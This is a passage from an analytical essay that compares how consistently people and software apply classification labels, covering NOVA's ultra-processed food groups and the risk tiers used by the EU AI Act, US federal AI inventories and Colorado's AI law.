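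Braesco and colleagues concluded that ingredient information had not made the answers more consistent. The two kappas are almost equal, but the lists contained different foods, and chance agreement was high for packaged foods because about 80 percent of the answers were "Group 4". Based on the published shares, two specialists picked at random would have agreed on about 77 percent of the packaged foods and 56 percent of the generic ones, compared with about 66 and 33 percent by chance. To test whether ingredient lists help, researchers would have to show people the same foods with and without them.

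The specialists mostly agreed on 90 of the 120 packaged foods, with 91 percent of answers placing them in Group 4. They disagreed much more about the other 30, which were mainly plain dairy products and breads. Braesco and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to NOVA's wording. NOVA's creators list unsweetened yogurt as an example of Group 1, but they also describe fermentation as typical of Group 3 and say that casein, lactose and whey, which are common in yogurt, occur only in ultra-processed products. A careful reader could therefore defend placing yogurt in Group 1, 3 or 4. Corn starch causes a similar problem. The creators list it as a Group 2 cooking ingredient, but few French households cook with it, so some specialists may have taken it as a marker of ultra-processing.

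Some specialists also seem to have relied on their general impression of a food. For orange juice listed as "commercial", 38.5 percent chose Group 4 and 34.5 percent chose Group 3. Only 0.6 percent chose Group 4 for fresh orange juice.

NOVA's definition of ultra-processed food has also varied considerably since the system first appeared, and so have the lists of examples that its creators and others published to help people apply it. Two researchers who use lists from different years can therefore disagree about a food even if each follows their list faithfully.

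### Trained coders

Critics of NOVA still cite the French kappas, for example in the September 2026 review *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life*. The usual reply is that the specialists had read a description of NOVA but had not been trained to apply it. Dicken (2026), in *The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food*, argues that coders need training because they have to infer why a manufacturer made a product, which manufacturers don't publish. According to Dicken, trained coders agree well.

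Several diet studies support this. For *Ultra-processed food consumption in UK adolescents*, two coders classified 4,784 foods and drinks and agreed on 97 percent. Most disagreements were among Groups 1, 2 and 3, and only 10 were about whether an item was ultra-processed, including a cottage pie and an ice cream. One coder had looked up the ingredients of branded products, while the other had gone by the name of the food. After both reviewed the ingredients, they agreed on all 10. This is a small number of foods, but it is better evidence than the French comparison that ingredient lists help, because both coders classified the same items.

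In a Chilean study, *Impact of the use of food ingredients and additives*, a third rater checked a random 5 percent of the records and reached a kappa of 0.95. *Ultra-Processed Food Intake Is Associated with High Consumption of Added Sugar* (Matzeller, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for two coders who classified 1,912 foods from the diets of American infants. It also reports conflicts over only 53 foods, or 3 percent, which is inconsistent with that kappa. Given how the foods were spread across the four groups, conflicts over 3 percent would produce a kappa of about 0.96, and a kappa of 0.78 implies conflicts over about 15 percent. Perhaps the 53 were only the foods that the two coders could not settle between themselves. Even a kappa of 0.78 is more than twice that of the French specialists.

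Training is probably only part of the explanation. Diet records contain many easy items, such as apples and plain rice, whereas a third of the French packaged foods were breads. The coders in each study also worked in one team and could share conventions. The Chilean team, for example, counted unbranded traditional bread as processed and packaged branded bread as ultra-processed. Another team could adopt a different rule, get a kappa of 0.95 among its own members, and still disagree with the Chilean team about how to classify bread. High agreement within a team shows that people can apply NOVA consistently, but it doesn't show that separate teams classify foods the same way.

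Coders also need enough information about the food. Many large health studies use questionnaires that ask how often people eat broad items like "lasagne", which could be homemade or factory-made. In *Categorising ultra-processed foods in large-scale cohort studies*, three researchers sorted the items from several American questionnaires. They settled a little over 70 percent in the first round. After they consulted experts and checked online grocery shops, about 4 percent of items from the adult questionnaires and 9 percent from those for younger people were still unresolved. They left these out of Group 4 but marked them so that later analyses could also try including them.

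*Ultra-processed Food and Obesity*, a review of the evidence, recommends analysing the data twice when the classification of some items is doubtful. It describes a multinational study that found a link with weight gain using both the lowest and the highest estimates of how much ultra-processed food people ate. Regulators can't handle doubtful items this way, because a company needs to know whether the duties apply to it.

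### Practitioners with their own AI systems

Companies that apply the AI Act often work more like the French specialists than like a trained pair of coders. A product manager reads the rules, perhaps with some guidance, and classifies one product that nobody else is classifying at the same time.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people in industry classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. They built a web tool that asks users in turn whether the Act applies, whether it bans the practice, whether the system falls under Annex I or Annex III, and whether an exemption applies. Two legal experts checked the questions. The researchers then tested the tool with employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They first watched 11 practitioners each classify a real system from their own work, such as software that looks for fights in video from trains.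 Then 67 others used the tool alone while it logged their clicks.

Ten of the first 11 participants answered a follow-up questionnaire, and half of those said they felt confident classifying a system with the tool on their own. Many had trouble with the Act's terms, including "AI system". "Safety component" was particularly hard, partly because the Act defined it differently from the EU's machinery law. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could misread the question without noticing. The study was done before the EU changed the Act's definition in July 2026. Several participants also misread the questions about banned practices. They thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often chose the wrong tier as a result.

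In the second phase, 21 of the 67 users said they had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the Article 6(1) question about other EU product laws. To answer it, a user has to know which of about 20 laws cover the product and when each requires an outside check. Schnitzer and colleagues think this is far more than most practitioners can reasonably know. Users rated having an expert to contact very highly, but only 6 of the 67 clicked for the contact details.

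These numbers measure difficulty, not agreement. The participants brought their own systems, and the study did not compare different people's answers about the same system, so it gives no kappa. The 46 users who reported no difficulty may have misread a question without realising it, and the French specialists were mostly confident even though they disagreed with each other. People can also struggle with a question and still all give the same answer.

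Some of the same researchers later measured agreement on the text of the Act instead of on AI systems. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) had four raters sort 87 requirements for high-risk systems by whether they address a risk specific to AI, prescribe a process or demand documents. The raters practised on 21 requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough. On the full set, which included those 21, kappa was 0.69. Agreement was lowest for the AI-specific risks, which required the most judgement. Shared instructions and practice may therefore help with legal categories as they do with foods. However, the raters all worked for the same institution, and the researchers warn that their agreement does not prove that they read the law correctly.

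### A decision tree with 16 users

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, Hanif (2023) asked several people to classify the same AI systems under a draft of the AI Act. One reason for the study was an earlier audit of enterprise systems, which had left the classification of 40 percent of them unclear. Seven of the 16 participants had a legal background. Participants sorted systems into four tiers (prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk), first using the text of the draft and then using a decision tree of up to 20 questions.

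Hanif chose eight systems. Four were meant to be obvious cases, including a spam filter and a chatbot, and four were borderline, including a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. Hanif measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance: 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Systems | Alpha with the text only | Alpha with the decision tree |
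|---|---|---|
| Four obvious systems | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Four borderline systems | 0.23 | 0.09 |

For the obvious systems, people agreed somewhat more when they used the tree. Alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.45 among those without legal training but fell from 0.51 to 0.43 among lawyers. Hanif also compared the answers with a key and found that accuracy rose from 65.6 to 71.9 percent, a small gain from 21 to 23 correct answers out of 32.

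The tree reduced agreement on the borderline systems. One was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment. Most participants called it high-risk when they used the text alone, but with the tree, most called it either prohibited or limited-risk, the tiers above and below.

The first question in the tree, whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights or EU values, probably explains much of this. Participants who answered no skipped the prohibited and high-risk tiers, while those who answered yes went on to questions about banned practices. One of these was whether the system exploits a vulnerable group, and some participants answered yes because the case involved children with autism. A small difference of opinion on the first question could therefore move a system by two tiers. One lawyer answered yes to that question even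 for the spam filter, on the grounds that it might endanger personal data.

The Act does not begin with a general question about harm, so the 0.09 partly results from how Hanif designed the tree. That figure is more relevant to proposals like Cabral's, under which providers would test the risk of their own systems, because that test would have to include a similar question.

The other figures also need caution because each system had only about eight answers per method, half of the participants had not known the Act beforehand, and Hanif picked the borderline systems because they were hard. The thesis does not show how well people would agree on a typical product under the final Act. Still, agreement was low even for systems that were supposed to be obvious, with an alpha of 0.32.

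### Language models as classifiers

Even if people disagree, software might apply the rules the same way each time. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, created a set of test questions for this purpose. They turned the AI Act's rules into flowcharts by hand, then had a large language model write 339 descriptions of AI systems: 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk. They then asked a system that combines a language model with a search of relevant documents to identify the risk tier.

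The software had an F1 score of 0.87 for the prohibited systems and 0.85 for the high-risk ones. For the high-risk category, F1 combines the share of systems the software calls high-risk that belong there with the share of all high-risk systems that it finds. If both shares were 85 percent, F1 would be 0.85.

These scores are good, but the test is easier than classifying real systems. The researchers told the model which tier to write each description for, then treated that tier as the correct answer. For the prohibited tier, they asked for descriptions that *explicitly* break the rules. The set probably contains few cases like the robot for children with autism, where informed people disagree. The answer key is also questionable in places. It uses the data requirements in Article 10 to help define the limited-risk tier, although the Act applies those requirements to high-risk systems. Software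 that followed the Act exactly could therefore lose marks.

A harder test would use real products that several lawyers had classified independently. Researchers could check whether the software agrees with the lawyers as often as the lawyers agree with one another. If the lawyers' kappa were only 0.5, a score of 0.85 against any one of them would be weak evidence that the software was right. If every company used the same software, their classifications would agree almost perfectly, even on the systems that the software got wrong.

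### Consistent labels for unlike things

A category can be perfectly reliable, in that everyone assigns the same systems to it, and still contain systems with very different hazards. If a law put every AI system whose name begins with a letter from A to M in its high tier, everyone would agree on which systems belonged there, but no one could infer a system's hazards from its tier. A compute threshold is far more sensible, but it can have the same weakness. People who know how much compute each model used will agree on which side of the threshold it falls, even when models on the same side differ greatly in what they can do.

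In the French study, 26 percent of the packaged foods that specialists most often put in Group 4 earned an A, the best grade in Nutri-Score, which grades foods by nutritional quality. More training might help the specialists agree on which foods belong in the group, but it would not change what is in the foods. Standard coding has a similar limit. *Handle with care*, a paper on the difficulties of research with NOVA, describes a standard way to code the foods in a large American diet survey. Researchers who use it make the same assumptions, so they can compare their results, but nobody has checked the method against food labels.

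Disagreement about how to classify items does not prove that a category's members differ. Two providers could put identical pressure sensors in different tiers because one of them misread "safety component".

How much disagreement matters depends on which items people disagree about. In the earlier example, the high tier had harms of 1, 1, 9 and 9 and the low tier had 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the label explained about 31 percent of the variation in harm. Suppose a second assessor also puts four systems in each tier but swaps one pair, so that the two assessors agree on six of the eight systems. If the second assessor swaps a system with a harm of 9 for one with a harm of 2, the second assessor's labels explain only 0.5 percent of the variation. If the swap is between a 1 and a 2, they explain about 40 percent, more than before. Kappa is 0.5 whichever pair is swapped, so a regulator who knew only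 the kappa could not tell these cases apart.

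## Reclassification studies: what changes when the definition changes

Reclassification studies sort the same items again under a changed definition or another system and count how many change category, whereas agreement studies give different people the same definition. Researchers can then check whether their original conclusions still hold. For example, if a link between ultra-processed food and weight gain disappears when researchers move packaged bread out of Group 4, the ultra-processed category, then the link depended on including bread in that group.

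A reclassification study can show how much the tiers depend on where the line is drawn, but not where it should be drawn. The number of systems that change tier doesn't show whether a new definition is better or worse. In the example of the eight invented systems, one new definition could drop the two systems with a harm of 1 from the high tier, and another could drop the two with a harm of 9. Each moves two systems. Under the first definition, the label explains 96 percent of the variation in harm. Under the second, it explains 11 percent, and systems in the high tier are on average less harmful than the rest.

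### Doubtful foods and a good menu

*Identifying and Estimating Ultraprocessed Food Intake in the US NHANES* (Steele, O'Connor, Juul and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a large American diet survey. With the paper's standard coding, Americans got about 58 percent of their calories from ultra-processed food. When the researchers coded doubtful foods in other ways, such as always choosing the more processed or the less processed group when a food could belong to either, the estimates ranged from about 53 to 60 percent.

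The conclusion that Americans get more than half their calories from Group 4 therefore still holds, probably because many of the largest sources, such as soft drinks and biscuits, are in Group 4 however the definition is read. An individual's estimated intake can change much more. Someone whose only packaged foods are bread and flavourless yogurt could go from a high intake of ultra-processed food to almost none. This matters for studies that compare people with high and low intakes, even if the national average hardly changes.

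Researchers can also keep the foods fixed and judge them by a different system. Hess, Comeau and colleagues (2023), in *Dietary Guidelines Meet NOVA*, designed a seven-day menu that followed American dietary guidelines but got 91 percent of its calories from ultra-processed foods. The menu included instant oatmeal, canned beans and ultra-filtered milk. It scored 86 out of 100 on the Healthy Eating Index, which measures how closely a diet follows those guidelines, while the average American diet scores about 59. The menu lost points mainly for too much salt and too little whole grain, and it was short of vitamin D, vitamin E and choline.

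The menu shows that a diet can be almost entirely ultra-processed and still do well on a nutritional score. It doesn't show that such diets are common, since the researchers chose the foods, or that the menu is healthy, since nobody ate it as part of the study. If processing causes harm in some way that nutrients do not capture, as NOVA's defenders believe, a nutritional score would miss it. Some of the foods also belong to Group 4 only in certain versions. Canned beans, for example, count as ultra-processed only if they contain a marker ingredient.

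### An audit of 106 company systems

The best-known attempt to sort a large set of AI systems under the EU's rules is an audit that predates the final AI Act and partly prompted Hanif's experiment with the decision tree. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. Using mainly the Commission's 2021 draft, appliedAI classified 106 examples from a public library of AI uses in ten business functions, such as marketing and human resources.

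Of the 106 systems, the auditors put 19 (18 percent) in the high-risk class and 44 (42 percent) in the low-risk class. They considered one system potentially prohibited. For the other 42 (40 percent), they could not tell whether the system was high-risk. The high-risk share would be 18 percent if none of the unclear systems were high-risk and 58 percent (61 / 106) if all of them were.

The range was much wider for some functions than for others:

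| Function | Systems | High-risk | Unclear | Possible share of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90–100% |
| Accounting and finance | 10 | 3 | 7 | 30–100% |
| IT and security | 11 | 2 | 6 | 18–73% |
| Production | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0–56% |
| Marketing and sales | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0–7% |
| All ten functions | 106 | 19 | 42 | 18–58% |

A company that buys software for hiring or marketing could therefore have predicted fairly well from the draft how that software would be classified, but an accounting department could not, because seven of its ten systems might have been placed in either category.

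The four main sources of doubt were critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and safety components. For instance, the draft covered some systems used on behalf of the police. Banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, but the auditors could not tell when a company with such a duty was acting on behalf of a public authority. It was also unclear whether software that predicts when a machine will need repairs could be a "component" of the machine, since it often runs outside it.

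According to appliedAI, people in the European institutions thought that most of the unclear systems could turn out to be low-risk, whereas companies in doubt would probably treat theirs as high-risk. In *The Brussels Sphinx's Riddle*, a legal analysis of Article 6, Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues (2025) warn that treating every doubtful system as high-risk would be very burdensome and could put a company at a competitive disadvantage. The number of systems subject to heavy duties may therefore depend as much on how companies classify unclear cases as on the text of the law.

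The Commission had estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. The auditors' 18 percent is only slightly higher, but the two figures are hard to compare because the audit covered general office functions and left out most AI built into products. Nine of its 19 high-risk systems came from human resources. Without the ten systems from that function, the minimum share would be 10 / 96, or about 10 percent, well within the Commission's range. The choice of examples therefore affects the minimum share much more than the maximum, which would still be 53 percent.

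At least one entry also looks like a mistake. It combines a shop's website search with a financial firm's voice check on callers, and is labelled high-risk because of the voice check. Under the final Act, such a check would not be high-risk if its only purpose were to confirm that callers are who they claim to be.

Another of the 19 involved software that the Energy Saving Trust, a British organisation that promotes efficient energy use, used to watch its network for signs of a cyber-attack. The auditors called it high-risk under the Commission's draft, assuming that the organisation helped to supply electricity. They noted that it would not be high-risk under the Council's version of November 2022, which said that components used only for cybersecurity were not safety components. The software's job and the damage from an attack it missed would be the same under both versions.

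### The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, address many of the auditors' questions. According to Cuatrecasas (2026), a law firm, the draft excludes systems intended exclusively for cybersecurity, so the Energy Saving Trust's software would stay out of the class.

The largest change in classification may come from paragraph 12 of the general principles, which covers systems that people can use for almost anything. The European Commission proposes that if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the whole system is high-risk. This applies especially when the uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

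Suppose two companies sell assistants built on the same language model. The first advertises its assistant for "any task in your office", while the second sells its assistant for drafting emails and rules out hiring, credit and other high-risk uses in all its materials. Under paragraph 12, the first assistant is high-risk and the second is not, although both could rank job applications equally well. The difference in marketing may still affect how much harm they do, since people are more likely to use a product for something its maker recommends. But a provider could leave the high-risk class by rewriting its materials, without making its assistant any worse at ranking applicants.

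DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes paragraph 12 of the guidelines as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The law firm points out that many providers advertise their general-purpose tools for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and may find the presumption hard to avoid. If a provider avoids it and a customer then uses the tool for hiring, the customer can take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the EU AI Act.

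Under the draft, the test for hiring software is whether it materially influences a decision about a person. A tool that filters, scores or ranks candidates will usually be high-risk, even if its maker calls it an assistant. A tool that puts CVs into a standard format, finds duplicates or schedules interviews can be exempt under Article 6(3), as long as it does not affect the substance of the decision. Providers cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a ranking system into several simpler tools, because the test applies to what the tools do together.

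In finance, DLA Piper's summary shows that small differences in purpose can decide whether a system is high-risk. The draft counts mortgages and ordinary loans as essential services, but not premium credit cards or special loans for leisure. A scoring program might therefore be high-risk when a bank uses it for mortgages but not when the bank uses it only for holiday loans. Programs that calculate how much capital a bank needs to hold against its loans are typically not high-risk, unless the bank also uses them to assess borrowers. The exception for fraud detection applies only when that is the system's main purpose.

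The administration of justice has a similar divide. Cuatrecasas reports that the draft leaves out tools used by lawyers because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. A program that researches case law could therefore be high-risk in a judge's office but not in a law firm. One reason to treat them differently is that a judge's error can directly decide a case, while a lawyer's argument still has to persuade the judge.

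Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, finds that part of the draft would widen the class, because it interprets the conformity-assessment test in Article 6(1) broadly enough to bring in substantially more systems. The amendment passed in July then narrowed the same route by redefining "safety component". The examples in the draft do not show how many products of each kind are on sale, so nobody can tell from them whether the class as a whole will grow or shrink.

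The Commission's guidelines for high-risk systems will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by late November. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) reported on other Commission work in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, including a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but did not report on final guidelines.

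### A change of label in the US government

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year and flag the ones that need extra safeguards. Under President Biden, they flagged uses as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced both labels with a single one, "high-impact". The change created a natural experiment, because many systems appear on lists from both before and after it.

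According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies flagged 351 uses in 2024, or 16.5 percent of those they reported, and 445 in 2025, or 12.3 percent. The number of flagged uses rose by about 27 percent, while their share fell by about a quarter. Someone could argue from the share that the new definition is laxer, or from the number that it is not.

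Neither figure isolates the effect of the new definition, because the lists of uses also changed. The total grew by 69 percent, to more than 3,600 uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA listed 425 uses, up from 18 the year before. The number rose because NASA had started to include research and development projects. Only one of the 425 uses was high-impact. Without NASA, the flagged share for 2025 would be about 14 percent, and the fall since 2024 would be less than 3 percentage points instead of about 4.

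Other reporting rules raise the high-impact share. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies collectively report 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, but they must still list every high-impact use individually. Collective reporting removes many harmless uses from the total, so the remaining list looks riskier.

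Estimates differ even for 2024. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an official summary from December 2024, put the share of rights- or safety-impacting uses at about 13 percent, while Brookings later put it at 16.5 percent. Both counts used the same definition, but they differ by nearly as much as the 2024 and 2025 shares do.

A better test is to follow individual systems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared on both lists under the same agency and name:

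| | High-impact in 2025 | Not high-impact in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2024 | 175 | 32 |
| Not flagged in 2024 | 8 | More than 785 |

Only 40 of these uses changed label. Treating the two definitions as two raters gives a kappa of about 0.87, far above that of the French specialists who classified foods. Flagged uses in the matched group fell by 12 percent, from 207 to 183. The other 262 high-impact uses in 2025 were new or had no match, so label changes for known systems explain little of the overall totals.

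The high kappa probably overstates how similar the definitions are. The same agencies classified their own systems both times, and an official who saw last year's label may have copied it. The matching also missed any system whose name had changed, which might include the systems an agency had altered most.

The 32 uses that lost their label were not all trivial. Nine were for law enforcement at the Department of Justice, and some of the 32 helped triage threats at FBI field offices or supported investigations. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The eight uses that gained a label included some for medical billing and diagnosis.

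Brookings presents "principal basis" as a new and narrower test that replaced "control or significantly influence". FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that both administrations' definitions relied on "a principal basis". The 2024 memo partly supports both accounts, since it used "principal basis" in its definitions and "control or significantly influence" for its list of uses presumed to be risky. The wording may therefore have changed less than the way agencies applied it.

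The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) flagged four uses in 2024. At least three are still on its 2025 list, and none has the high-impact label. One is a system built with Palantir that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS presumed it was high-impact but then decided it was not, because it only extracts data and is not a principal basis for decisions. The fourth use helped staff work through a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. A very similar entry appears in 2025, but it no longer mentions recommending which reports to read first. The new label may be reasonable if HHS removed that function, but if only the description changed, the label reflects the wording of the entry more than the children's safety.

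Across the government, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not. Counting all of them as high-impact would raise the 2025 share from 12.3 to about 15 percent. That range is much narrower than the one in appliedAI's audit, partly because agencies could not call a use "unclear". Under Biden, agencies could also rule out presumed uses, so the 110 are not simply a result of the new definition.

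Labels can also change when the definition stays the same. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory under rules in force since the previous year. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department removed the high-impact label from a few uses and added it to one, a screening tool for airport security. The department gave no reason for removing the label from a mobile identity check for travellers, and it deleted the information about that system's safeguards. It also moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" status. The plate reader kept its high-impact label, but limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards.

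Some of the 40 changes between 2024 and 2025 might therefore have happened without a new definition. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know how often agencies change labels in years when the definition stays the same. An agency may also apply a label without doing what the label requires. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

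### Colorado drops "high-risk"

Colorado changed both the category of AI systems it regulates and the duties it imposes. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" systems, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, were those that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as education, jobs, lending, healthcare, housing and insurance. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern that the state was overregulating AI.

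Colorado's governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk AI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the new scope narrower, because the technology must process personal data and its output must "materially influence" a consequential decision. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* argues that the new term makes the law broader. The statutory definition it quotes includes any technology that computes on personal data to produce scores, rankings or other information that helps someone make a decision about an individual.

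Both descriptions can be right, because the definition of the technology is broad enough to include fairly simple software that nobody would call AI, but the duties apply only when the output materially influences one of the listed decisions. A program that scores tenants with a fixed formula could therefore be covered for the first time, while one that only sorts their applications alphabetically should not be. The personal-data condition probably excludes few systems that matter, since it is hard to make a decision about someone without using data about them.

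The clearest losses are among the duties. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the legislature removed the duty to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, the annual impact assessments, the risk-management programme and all references to algorithmic discrimination. Companies must instead tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable decisions, and provide ways to correct data and get a meaningful human review. Small businesses that use the technology also lose the exemption they had under the old law. Goodwin thinks the new law is far from gutting the earlier protections, and expects its scope and liability provisions to influence how companies behave.

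The new duties are probably easier to justify for a mixed group of systems. An explanation and a chance to correct the data can help someone whether a tenant-scoring program used biased records or confused two people with the same name. But both come after the decision and depend on the person noticing that something is wrong. An applicant who gets a plausible explanation may never learn that the program rejects one ethnic group more often than another. An impact assessment could find that pattern before anyone lost a home, but only if the company did it well.

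The laws also differ in how much an AI output has to influence a decision. HHS plans to use AI to review scholarship essays from future nurses and doctors and "do the first cut at scoring". If a person still makes every final award, the agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for the decision. HHS has not labelled the tool high-impact. A tool that scores individuals this way would normally be high-risk under the EU's draft test for hiring software. Under either of Colorado's tests, the answer might depend on whether anyone reads the essays that get low scores, because if nobody does, the tool has in effect rejected those applicants.

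No one has counted how many systems entered or left the scope of Colorado's AI law when the state changed it. The old law never took effect, so companies did not have to identify their high-risk systems under it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

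## Outcome records: food cohorts and AI incidents

A label that is easy to apply and holds up when its definition changes can still be a poor guide to harm. Testing how well a label tracks harm requires records of what happened to people. Nutrition researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people for years, and some have used the resulting records to compare kinds of ultra-processed food. For AI, there are only collections of reported incidents, which are much harder to interpret.

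### Splitting the ultra-processed group

In a cohort study of diet, researchers ask people who do not have a disease what they eat, then follow them for years to see who gets it. They often report the result as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of new cases among people who eat more of something divided by the rate among otherwise similar people who eat less. A ratio of 1.17 means the rate is 17 percent higher. Each ratio has a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the study has not shown a clear link in either direction.

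Most studies of ultra-processed food use the total amount a person eats from Group 4. To split the group, researchers replace that total with separate amounts for soft drinks, bread, processed meat and so on, all in the same statistical model. The estimate for bread then comes from comparing people who eat different amounts of ultra-processed bread but similar amounts of the other subtypes.

Dicken, Dahm and colleagues (2024), in *Food consumption by degree of food processing*, did this with data from eight countries in EPIC, a large European study that recruited people in the 1990s. Of 311,892 participants, 14,236 developed type 2 diabetes over an average of about 11 years. Each extra 10 percent of a person's food, by weight, that came from the ultra-processed group went with a hazard ratio of 1.17. Adjusting for sugar, salt, saturated fat and how closely people followed a Mediterranean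 diet barely changed it. The subtypes gave very different results:

| Ultra-processed subtype | Hazard ratio for diabetes, per 10% of food weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Savoury snacks | 2.77 | 1.09–7.05 |
| Animal-based products, such as processed meat | 2.25 | 1.96–2.57 |
| Sweetened drinks, with sugar or sweeteners | 1.25 | 1.22–1.28 |
| Ready meals | 1.16 | 1.01–1.35 |
| Sweets and desserts | 0.89 | 0.84–0.95 |
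| Sauces and spreads | 0.78 | 0.60–1.02 |
| Bread, biscuits and breakfast cereals | 0.65 | 0.57–0.73 |
| Plant-based alternatives | 0.46 | 0.26–0.82 |

Some of these figures look more dramatic than they are because the unit is large. Ten percent of the average participant's daily food and drink weighed about 276 grams. That is less than a can of cola but roughly ten small bags of crisps, so the 2.77 for savoury snacks applies to a diet that hardly anyone eats. Per 50 grams a day, the ratio would be about 1.16 for animal-based products and 1.04 for sweetened drinks. The animal-based products look worse per gram, but people can easily drink several hundred grams of cola a day.

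Heart disease and stroke show a similar split. *Are all ultra-processed foods bad?* (Louie, 2025), a critical review of NOVA, describes results from three American cohorts of health professionals with more than 206,000 participants. Those who ate the most ultra-processed food had a hazard ratio of 1.11 for cardiovascular disease compared with those who ate the least. Sugary drinks and processed meats had ratios of up to 1.25, while bread, cold cereals, yogurt and some savoury snacks had ratios below 1. When the researchers left sugary drinks and processed meats out of the total, the overall ratio fell to 1.00, so these two subtypes accounted for more or less the whole link in those cohorts.

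*Why causal effects of ultra-processed foods cannot be identified*, by Fridén, Mai and colleagues, reviews six cohort studies of type 2 diabetes with 635,332 participants in total. The studies measured intake in different units, so the paper compares the direction of their results instead of averaging them. Most of the studies linked ready meals, meat products and sweetened drinks with more diabetes. Most found no clear link for bread and cereals, packaged snacks, or sauces and spreads. Dairy products and sweets were generally linked with less diabetes.

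Nearly half of those participants appear to come from EPIC, so the review is only partly independent of it. Fridén and colleagues also judged the risk of bias to be moderate or high in all six studies. Only one study updated its dietary data during follow-up, which in some cases lasted more than twenty years.

### The defence of the whole category

Khandpur and eight co-authors defended the category in *Nature Food* in 2026. Other dietary exposures are just as mixed, as Khandpur told the EWUU Institute for Preventive Health, and evidence about them has informed policy all the same. The paper also answers four common criticisms:

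- Critics say that NOVA distinguishes poorly between industrial processes. Khandpur and colleagues reply that epidemiologists often rely on substitutes like NOVA's marker ingredients.
- Critics call the boundary arbitrary because some ultra-processed foods have a good balance of nutrients. The reply is that NOVA is deliberately independent of nutrients, which do not fully explain how people's bodies and eating habits respond to food.
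- Critics say that the biological mechanisms are unclear. According to the defence, some are already known, and a category can predict disease before anyone has worked out the rest.
- Critics say that observational studies cannot settle whether these diets cause disease. Khandpur and colleagues consider such studies better suited than randomised trials to finding the risks of human diets, and would draw conclusions about causes from both kinds of evidence together.

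They conclude that the evidence supports precautionary advice and regulation to limit people's exposure to ultra-processed food.

The two sides disagree more about what to do with the findings than about the findings themselves. Khandpur knows the subtype results, having co-written a study of diabetes in the same three American cohorts. In that study, the fifth of participants who ate the most ultra-processed food had a 28 percent higher risk of diabetes than the fifth who ate the least, according to the review *Dietary Patterns Influence Chronic Disease Risk and Health Outcomes in Older Adults*. The study also linked wholegrain bread, cereals and yogurt with less diabetes.

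Most dietary exposures are mixed, but researchers split them when the parts turn out to differ. Fridén and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that linked potatoes with diabetes. When the researchers separated chips from boiled, baked and mashed potatoes, only chips were associated with a higher risk. Advice to eat fewer potatoes would have been based on a correct prediction but would have been poor advice about most potatoes.

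Fridén and colleagues tested how far this problem can go by combining sugary drinks, processed meat, red meat, refined grains and vegetables into an invented food group, the "terrible five". Among 52,201 Danes, the quarter who ate the most of it had a 14 percent higher rate of diabetes than the quarter who ate the least. Vegetables on their own were associated with a lower rate. A group can therefore predict disease even when one of the foods in it appears to protect against it.

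The experiment does not show that NOVA's group is as artificial as the terrible five, because ultra-processed foods are made in similar ways, while the terrible five have nothing in common except that the researchers chose them.

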